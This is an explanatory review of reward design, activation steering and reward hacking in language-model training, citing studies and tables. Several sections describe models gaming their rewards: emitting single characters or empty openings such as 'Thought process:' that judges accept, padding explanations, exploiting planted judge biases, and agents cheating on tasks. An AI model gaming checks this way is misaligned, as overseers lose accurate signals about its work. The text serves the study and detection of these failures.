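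Long answers are harder. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several of these rewards on short mathematics answers, long proofs and general instructions. Using the probability of the whole reference amounts to an exact-match reward, and for a long answer this probability is so close to zero that the model learns nothing. Its logarithm still gives a usable signal, because a rise from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁹ adds 2.3 to the log-probability. The update for the log-probability reward is

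E[log p(y*|x, z) ∇log p(z|x) + ∇log p(y*|x, z)]

with z drawn from the model. The first term is RL on the reasoning, and the second is SFT on the reference answer.

On short mathematics answers, this reward did at least as well as marking answers right or wrong. On long answers it only matched SFT, and the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, so the method had largely turned into SFT. Measures that preserved the reasoning made performance worse. The intermediate target therefore works best on short answers with one natural wording, which a verifier can often check anyway.

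In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) try to relax the requirement on wording. Their reward is the expected probability that the model would produce the reference answer, given the answer it just produced. A model that answers "0.5" can earn partial or nearly full credit when the reference is "1/2", if it treats the two as interchangeable. The model being trained therefore judges which answers are equivalent, so its mistakes become errors in the reward.

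## Steering vectors built from answer tokens and from whole responses

Researchers who add a steering vector to a model's activations also have to choose a target. They can compute the vector from the activations at a single answer token or choose it for its effect on whole responses.

### From an answer letter to a vector

The best-known method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It has four steps:

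1. Write multiple-choice questions in which one option shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. For example, a question may ask whether the model consents to a change that makes it use more slang.
2. Make two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour ("A" or "B") and one ending with the other letter.
3. Run the model on both copies and record one layer's activations at the answer letter.
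4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.

The vector is therefore

v = (1/N) Σ [a(q, c₊) − a(q, c₋)]

where N is the number of questions and a(q, c) is the list of activations at letter c after question q. When the model later answers a user, the researchers add αv to the same layer's activations at every position after the prompt. A positive multiplier α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

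The two copies of a question differ by a single token, so subtracting their activations removes most of what is unrelated to the answer, but not the effect of the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for "A" and "B" always formed separate groups. From about a third of the way through the layers, the activations also separated by whether the answer showed the behaviour.

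Steering vectors built from answer letters can also affect free-text answers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the sycophancy vector raised GPT-4's average sycophancy rating of these answers from 0.58 to 1.26. SFT on the same multiple-choice questions, with the sycophantic letter as the target, lowered the rating to zero. But for five of the other six behaviours, SFT raised the free-text rating more than the vector did. For example, SFT raised the refusal rating from 4.62 to 5.34, while the vector didn't change it. The researchers used a vector multiplier of 1 and didn't tune the SFT runs, so these results don't establish which method generalizes better.

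### Inputs that moved the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on individual questions as well as on average. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets in two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they took the model's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit for the other answer. They repeated this at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences, whose slope is the steerability. If the difference rises from −1 at a multiplier of −1 to 2 at a multiplier of 1, the steerability is 1.5.

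On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, so adding the vector made the intended answer less likely. A vector can do this and still work on average. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the vector that minimizes

E[‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²]

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two answers. They note that this guarantees nothing about any particular input. Suppose that, along one direction, h₊ − h₋ is 3 for 60% of questions and −1 for the rest. The mean is 1.4, and adding it moves the remaining 40% the wrong way.

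Tan and colleagues also found what they call steerability bias. The vector for one dataset about corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, worked better when the intended answer was "B", while the vector for one about self-awareness worked better when it was "A". With "Yes" and "No" as the options, vectors tended to work better towards "Yes". These differences appeared even though the researchers had balanced the training data so that each letter and each word was the intended answer equally often.

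Balancing cancels a difference between "A" and "B" that is the same in both halves of the data, but it doesn't make the vector equally effective in both halves. Steerability bias differs from a model's tendency to pick one letter too often. A developer can correct that tendency by adjusting the logits, but the adjustment doesn't change how far the vector shifts the logits. In some datasets these biases explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

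The vectors carried over to changed prompts fairly well. Tan and colleagues built them with ordinary prompts and tested them with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because developers mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

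### Does the answer letter cause the unreliability?

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this in Llama-2-7B-Chat by building vectors from seven types of training prompt for 36 datasets of the same kind. Four types ended with the answer, as in CAA. The other three stopped just before the answer and used instructions or worked examples to specify the behaviour, so the activations came from the point where the model was about to choose.

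No type of vector clearly did best, yet the vectors were often quite different. Pairs built from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Across all the datasets, steering moved about a third of test questions the wrong way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

This makes it unlikely that reading the activations at the answer letter is the main problem. The test is incomplete, though, because each vector still came from one token position and each test question had only two possible answers.

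Two measurements of the training activations predicted reliability much better. The first is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each question's activation difference and the final vector. The second is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the line between their averages. When the differences pointed the same way and the two groups barely overlapped, the vector had a larger effect and shifted fewer questions in the wrong direction. A developer can calculate both measurements before using the vector.

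In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that one linear direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. The evidence fits this but doesn't prove it, because a dataset that mixes several behaviours under one label would also give scattered differences, even if the model had a clean direction for each behaviour.

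### From multiple choice to free text

A steering vector that changes which answer letter a model chooses may have little effect on its written answers. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models of seven or eight billion parameters. On new multiple-choice questions, the chosen vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the directions of the chosen vectors did contain information about the behaviours.

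Raj then tested three of the behaviours on open-ended prompts. A language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them, and the model made up slightly more in both hallucination conditions. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and didn't check the judge against human ratings, so the small differences may mean little.

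Steering also reduced abilities in ways that the multiple-choice tests didn't detect. Raj had chosen steering strengths meant to lower scores by no more than three points on any of three multiple-choice tests of general ability. Accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell by about ten points on average, although most of the individual drops were small enough to be due to chance.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, argue that the activation at the answer letter may misrepresent the behaviour. In one of their examples, the user has found buried gold, and option A is to keep it secretly. The researchers appended "A" to the question, added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, and let Llama 2 continue. It wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth without telling anyone. If the model's continuation contradicts the letter, the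 activations at the letter may be a poor guide to what it would write. Panickssery and colleagues report instead that continuations generally agree with the letter. The disagreement probably matters most for unethical options, which safety training has taught the model to reject.

### Training a vector on whole responses

Instead of averaging activations, a developer can treat v as a set of trainable numbers and keep the model's weights frozen. The simplest loss is the ordinary language-modelling one,

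−log p(y⁺ | x; v)

where y⁺ is a complete response that shows the behaviour and "; v" means that the vector is switched on.

Cao and colleagues use preference pairs instead. Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), adapts the DPO loss to a vector:

−log σ(dβ log [p(y⁺|x; dv)/p(y⁺|x)] − dβ log [p(y⁻|x; dv)/p(y⁻|x)])

Here y⁻ is a response that shows the opposite behaviour, and d is randomly 1 or −1. When d is −1, the model runs with the vector subtracted, and the loss rewards it for preferring y⁻. This trains the same vector to work in both directions. On four personas, including power-seeking, BiPO gave a wider range of behaviour in free text than CAA. It also beat a mean difference computed from free-form pairs of texts, so dropping the multiple-choice format was not enough to match BiPO.

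Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that BiPO holds the model too close to its original behaviour, because it compares every probability with the one before steering. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops that comparison. With the vector added, its loss is

−log σ((b/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺|x; v) − (1/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻|x; v))

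where |y| is the length of a response. The weight b is log p(y⁻|x) − log p(y⁺|x) in the unsteered model, or 1 if that is larger. A desired response that the model would almost never write therefore counts for more. A second term trains the model to prefer y⁻ once the vector's direction has been removed from its activations.

Wu and colleagues compared the three losses on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which a model must include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. The concept might be terms related to apple trees. A judge gives 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 2 and 0.5 points scores 1.0, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero.

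The table gives the scores on four Gemma models. All rows except prompting use a single vector, and the mean-difference scores come from the original benchmark.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
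| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

RePS beat language modelling every time, but by only 1% to 3% on the two largest models. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat both in five of the six columns. The vectors outperformed prompting when they were used to suppress a concept and the user told the model to ignore its instructions. In that test, on the 27-billion-parameter model, the RePS vector scored 0.73 and the better of two prompting methods scored 0.28.

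BiPO's scores are surprisingly low, given that it had beaten the mean difference on personas. But the tasks are very different. Sounding more ambitious may be a fairly natural change to a model's answers, while bringing apple trees into an answer about programming may be very unnatural. This difference fits Wu and colleagues' explanation, though a different team also ran and tuned the method, which may have affected the scores.

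All three losses, including the two that use preferences, score specific texts. Another language model wrote the responses containing the concept, and training adjusts the vector to make those exact responses more probable, either in absolute terms or relative to other responses. The steered model generates no text during training. *AxBench* instructs the model writing the responses to include the concept even at the expense of coherence, so the target texts aren't always good answers. A judge evaluates meaning only after training, to choose the multiplier and score the results.

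### Persona vectors and other averages over responses

Open-ended answers have no natural counterpart to the answer letter. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes several substitutes, including the last token of the response and the last token of a prompt that tells the model how to behave. Another option is to average over the whole response.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025, start from a plain-language description of a character trait. As Lambert explains, an automatic procedure turns the description into two groups of activations, one from responses with the trait and one from responses without it, and the vector is the difference between their means. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, including after fine-tuning accidentally shifts a model's personality. They can also monitor the trait without changing anything by measuring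 how far the model's activations point along the vector. Later researchers built vectors for both ends of the five main personality dimensions used in psychology and found that they could combine these vectors.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a similar method. The model answers each prompt under an aligned system prompt and again under a malicious one, and a classifier is trained to distinguish the averaged activations of the two sets of answers. The classifier's direction also separated individual tokens, so the method can check each token and steer only those on the malicious side of a threshold.

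This addresses a weakness that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out in CAA, which adds the same amount no matter how much of the behaviour is already present. But if the malicious answers are also shorter or ruder, the averaged vector will contain shortness and rudeness too.

### Aiming at an internal feature

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) chooses a steering vector by its effect on the text a model writes. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. Adding a feature's own direction can have unexpected effects. For example, one feature was active on the names of months that follow a day, but adding its direction made the model write years.

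The researchers therefore measured the effects directly. They added a vector, let the model write many short texts, ran those texts back through the model, and recorded how much each feature's average activity had changed. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes y from a vector x:

y = xM + b

To raise feature j, they use

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

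scaled to length 1. Mⱼ is the column of M for that feature. The second term counteracts b, the changes that tend to appear whichever vector they add.

The method averaged 0.36 for topic and coherence combined on nine topics, such as weddings and London, compared with 0.22 for a mean difference and 0.13 for the feature's own direction. It is closer to a meaning-level target than any of the losses on written responses, because any wording that activates the feature counts and the measurements come from the model's own steered text. Features take the place of a judge here, but text can activate them while covering only a small part of the topic. At very high strengths, the London vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

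Finding the right feature is a separate difficulty. On *AxBench*, adding feature directions scored below even the mean difference. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select such features and came close to the benchmark's LoRA results.

### Side effects of steering against over-refusal

A vector that makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests could also weaken its refusal of harmful ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four models. To guard against this, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of desired behaviour. The table shows the results for the mean-difference vector. Safety scores come from a model that detects harmful content, and 100 is the safest.

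| Model | Harmless requests answered (%), before and after | Safety on harmful requests, before and after | Safety with a jailbreak added, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84, 92 | 97, 93 | 55, 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84, 94 | 88, 86 | 60, 44 |
| Llama 3B | 68, 100 | 95, 87 | 92, 77 |
| Gemma 2B | 63, 81 | 92, 96 | 60, 44 |

Tests on plain harmful requests alone would have shown little damage, but safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* reports that the problem extends beyond over-refusal and jailbreaks.

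One of the five methods trains on whole responses by maximizing the likelihood of written compliant answers. It still reduced safety under jailbreaks, though usually by less than the mean difference did, but it also reduced over-refusal less. On Qwen, it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 29 points.

Another method computes separate directions for false refusals and justified ones, then removes the part of the first that overlaps with the second. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. The two kinds of refusal may be entangled in ways that one subtraction can't undo. The vectors may also have failed on jailbreaks because the training examples contained none, just as some refusals hold only in the situations covered by training. Adding jailbreaks to the examples would help distinguish these explanations.

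### Is the target at fault, or the single direction?

Some of the *AxBench* scores can be compared fairly directly, because they are for interventions that have the same form and differ only in how researchers find them. A single vector trained by language modelling scored more than twice as high as the mean difference in every available column. The two sets of scores come from different experiments, but the original benchmark's own trained single-direction method also scored at least about twice as high as the mean difference. So for adding a concept to a response, much of the mean difference's weakness comes from how it picks a direction.

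Wu and colleagues also kept the RePS loss but replaced the vector with two more flexible methods, applied in four layers. On the 2-billion-parameter model at layer 20, this raised the score from 0.61 to about 0.80. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the single vector scored 1.27, while the flexible methods scored 0.98 and 0.44. The flexible methods may have needed more tuning, but these results give no evidence that using a single direction is the main obstacle on large models.

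Concepts may be an easy case, however. Mentioning apple trees is much the same task whatever the user asks, while a good refusal policy has to treat similar requests differently. A fixed shift can't do that by itself, and Braun's scattered activation differences suggest that many attitudes and opinions pose the same difficulty. But the mean difference is the best vector only for matching activations, so its failure on a dataset doesn't show that no single direction would work there.

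Reinforcement learning offers a way to find out, because it can train a vector on a reward without a fixed target text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies vectors trained this way for reasoning. In image generation, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares two ways of finding steering vectors for the same frozen model. Vectors fitted to imitate a model already trained with RL recovered most of its improvement, while vectors trained directly on the reward exceeded it. The shortfall therefore came from the fitting, not from using vectors. Image models may differ from language models, but researchers could run the same comparison on the datasets where CAA moved almost half the questions the wrong way.

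## Training runs in which the reward was gamed

To detect gaming during a training run, researchers score the same responses again with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. If the training reward keeps rising while the judge's score stalls or falls, the model is probably gaming the reward.

### Scoring the same responses twice

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. They could predict the height of the peak from the size of the proxy.

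According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The paper defines overoptimization as the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward increases. Later researchers found that the gold score rises and then falls in the same way with methods like DPO.

The reference score usually comes from another model, which may share the training judge's mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes detection reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

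### Rules that reject correct answers

A rule-based verifier is a program that uses handwritten rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent. A model-based verifier is a language model that makes the same decision. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on mathematics, first on a fixed set of 8,000 responses and then as rewards in RL. In both cases, GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators (a kappa of 0.93), provided the reference verdicts.

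When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct about 99% of the time or more. But they rejected correct answers written in unexpected forms, such as "45°" when the reference answer was "π/4". On responses from a strong reasoning model, one widely used verifier accepted 95% of the correct answers in an easier dataset, 88% in a harder one and only 47% in a set of general science questions. The rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

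For RL, Huang and colleagues added a model that rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. The table gives that model's precision (the share of the answers it accepted that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) on those rejected answers. The last column gives the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks, using the best saved version from each run. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0 before training.

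| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |
| Rules and General-Verifier, another fine-tuned model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 |

Recovering some of the missed credit added about two points. Fine-tuning made the small verifier more accurate on both measures, but most of the benefit in RL disappeared.

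### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

For about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's score. Then the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as "{", or with long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted both. When the reward came from rules alone, it stayed close to GPT-4o's score throughout training.

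The same failure occurred on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on harder mathematics and about 200 on general science. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 36.4% before training, 41.4% after training with rules alone and 35.9% after training with the fine-tuned verifier.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of attack on each verifier, using 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made the small verifier easier to fool with misleading opening phrases (from 21.7% of attempts to 35.0%) and with empty symbols (from 23.6% to 29.5%), but harder to fool with gibberish (from 20.8% to 10.6%). The original verifier was already easy to fool, but its RL run showed no gaming.

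The researchers suggest that the model in training was too weak to exploit the original verifier. But the same model exploited the fine-tuned verifier, so chance in what it sampled may also have mattered. The prompts differed too, since the fine-tuned verifier saw the original problem, while the other saw only the two answers it had to compare.

A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning held up much better. Six representative attacks succeeded against this 3-billion-parameter model at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues used it in RL, the training reward never differed from GPT-4o's verdicts by more than 0.004, and accuracy on a competition mathematics test was still at its highest when the run ended. They recommend such verifiers because a misleading answer has no written reasoning to steer. That explanation is plausible, but this verifier was also larger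 than the one that failed and was trained on different data.

### Empty phrases that pass as correct answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness when one of their RL runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and often contained only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these as correct even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

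The researchers then gave many judges ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, for questions from five datasets. The table gives each judge's average acceptance rate and its highest rate for any one response on any one dataset. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Average accepted (%) | Highest accepted (%) | Agreement with people |
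|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well, but Qwen accepted empty responses more than four times as often as GPT-4o did. On VerifyBench, a test of ordinary verification, Qwen reached 94.3% accuracy and a rule-based verifier reached 67.0%. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked Qwen, but using Qwen as the judge ruined the training run.

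Much of the problem came from showing the judge the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. A capable judge that sees the question may solve the problem itself and then compare its own answer with the reference. Huang and colleagues found that the same model accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time, perhaps because their prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

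Having the judge reason step by step and vote over five attempts was unreliable. It lowered the average rate for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter one from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Master-RM, the judge in the last row of the table, is the researchers' remedy. They took the first sentence from each of 20,000 solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the sentences matched the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. RL would still explore new phrases, and some that fool Master-RM probably exist. With GPT-4o as the judge, "mental process", a variant of "Thought process:", worked 16.1% of the time on school mathematics.

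### Rubrics scored by a weak judge and a strong one

For requests that a verifier can't check, one alternative to a reward model is a rubric, a list of things that a good response to a particular prompt should contain. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the response meets it and 0 if not.

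For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, changing only the judge between runs. They compared each judge with a panel of three frontier models from different companies. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of criteria, depending on the subject. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

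With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

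HealthBench, a separate medical test, gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of judge and subject, so the exact peak might differ in another run. However, two larger models trained with the weak judge on medical questions showed the same growth in wrongly credited criteria.

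Many of the judges' mistakes were ordinary misreadings. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In another fifth, the response discussed the right topic without making the required claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the model write responses y with the rubric C in its prompt, and then measured how probable it found them without the rubric:

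Δ = average of [log p(y|x) − log p(y|x, C)]

with both log-probabilities averaged over tokens. Δ is normally below zero, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to do without being told what the rubric asks for. It closely followed the panel's score in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge it levelled off or reversed partway through training, while the judge's own score gave no reason to stop.

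### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse responses. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's medical responses from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them.

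On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to content a response should include and only 8.6% to checking accuracy or avoiding faults. A model could get a higher reward by adding relevant-sounding claims. The trained model's responses became longer and included more false statements, but the researchers haven't shown that the weighting caused this, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

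This also makes the improvement on HealthBench less reassuring. HealthBench uses rubrics too, with about three quarters of their weight on things a response should contain. The strong judge prevented much of the false credit, but both the reward and the test may have given higher scores to the same long-winded style.

### Biases planted in a judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases a model will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted them. One judge scored a response against its rubric, a second checked for an irrelevant feature, and the reward was

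rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response had the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, blessings for the user and praise for the response itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately with each feature on instruction-following and medical tasks.

Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which it began, defined by a growing gap between the two scores and the feature spreading among high-scoring responses. It also gives the feature's odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A ratio above 1 means successful responses were more likely than unsuccessful ones to have the feature.

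| Task | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Gaming began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good responses. This makes sense because RL reinforces everything in a successful response, including features that didn't contribute to its success. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the differences in timing matter in practice, since a developer who stopped checking at step 400 would have missed both cases of self-praise.

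The two runs without gaming rewarded blessings in instruction-following and format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues think the model produced these features too rarely to encounter the bonus, and that longer training might have changed this. In the instruction-following run that rewarded format, gaming did begin, but the format then spread more slowly than other features did, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. The model succeeded only 66% of the time even when asked for the format directly.

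Gaming didn't always leave the model worse than before training. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias. It reached 44.4 with the bonus for particular words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessings, but fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. With the first two bonuses, gaming mainly made the model improve less than it otherwise would have.

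Wang and colleagues also built an agent that compared early and later responses in the training logs to find when gaming began. The best version was off by 20 steps on average across the six starting points, and most of the error came from one run. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. Blessings or self-praise may look harmless in a single response, and the problem becomes clear only when they appear in many responses.

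### Exact programs that check part of the goal

A program can apply its rules perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with automated access controls, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model had to state the decision and which features led to it. Because the controls are small programs, the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered.

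The true score is mainly the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of cited features that matter) and recall (the fraction of features needed for the decision that the explanation cites). One simpler verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. The simpler verifier gives full marks because the cited features are sufficient. But precision is only 3/8, so the true score is about 0.55.

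The model learned to pad its explanations. After 150 training steps with an incomplete verifier, its reward on unseen controls was 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Using the true score as the reward instead raised that score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. A second incomplete verifier, which measured recall but not precision, also led to padding, with a reward of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

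Checking only the allow-or-block decision produced a different failure. The model already got almost every decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps all of its responses earned the same reward, which left no difference to learn from. The model got a perfect reward without exploiting a loophole, but it stopped learning and its true score drifted down to 0.714.

Training with a language-model judge did no measurable harm in the same experiment. The model reached a true score of 0.865, close to the average for training with the true score. An exact program therefore isn't always a safer reward than a judge of meaning, because a judge that checks the whole goal with a few mistakes can be better than a program that checks half of it perfectly.

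Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency check did so 21% of the time, and the decision check 50%, the same as guessing. They recommend auditing a verifier this way and checking whether it tends to score too high or too low. The audit predicted the kind of failure fairly well, but not its size. Training with the sufficiency check lowered the true score by about 0.22 points in the original setup, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 when they repeated it with different software and models. All the models had about four billion parameters.

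Tests for code can also be incomplete in this way. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Rajan, which found that 28.5% of the tasks in a popular coding benchmark accept an incorrect solution.

### Missed credit and false credit

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the rule-based verifier failed mostly by rejecting correct answers, which limited how much the model improved. The fine-tuned verifier failed by accepting wrong answers, which eventually destroyed what the model had learned. This fits the theory of verifier errors, in which one wrong answer that always passes can matter more than many scattered mistakes.

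Missed credit is sometimes more damaging than false credit. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found this when they added random errors of both kinds to RL on school mathematics. Random missed credit removes some of the few successes a struggling model could learn from, while random false credit gives the model no particular trick to learn.

The access-control experiment showed a similar problem. Random errors in reading which features an explanation cited made the verifier score responses too low on average. With a 15% error rate for each feature, the true score fell to 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, about as low as after training with the sufficiency check. False credit did more damage relative to how often a verifier preferred the worse explanation, by a factor of 2.3 in the original experiment and 3.2 in the replication. The second estimate is very uncertain,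 ranging from 1.0 to 10.5.

False credit is also harder to notice. When the verifier was noisy, the score it gave fell along with the true one, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, but when it rewarded padding, the score it gave was nearly perfect. This is a good reason to prefer a verifier that is somewhat too strict, as long as it still accepts enough correct answers for the model to learn from. It is also why the successful training runs with BLEU needed a separate judge to show that the gains were real.

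### How often current agents cheat

Finished models also cheat when people use them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios and covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

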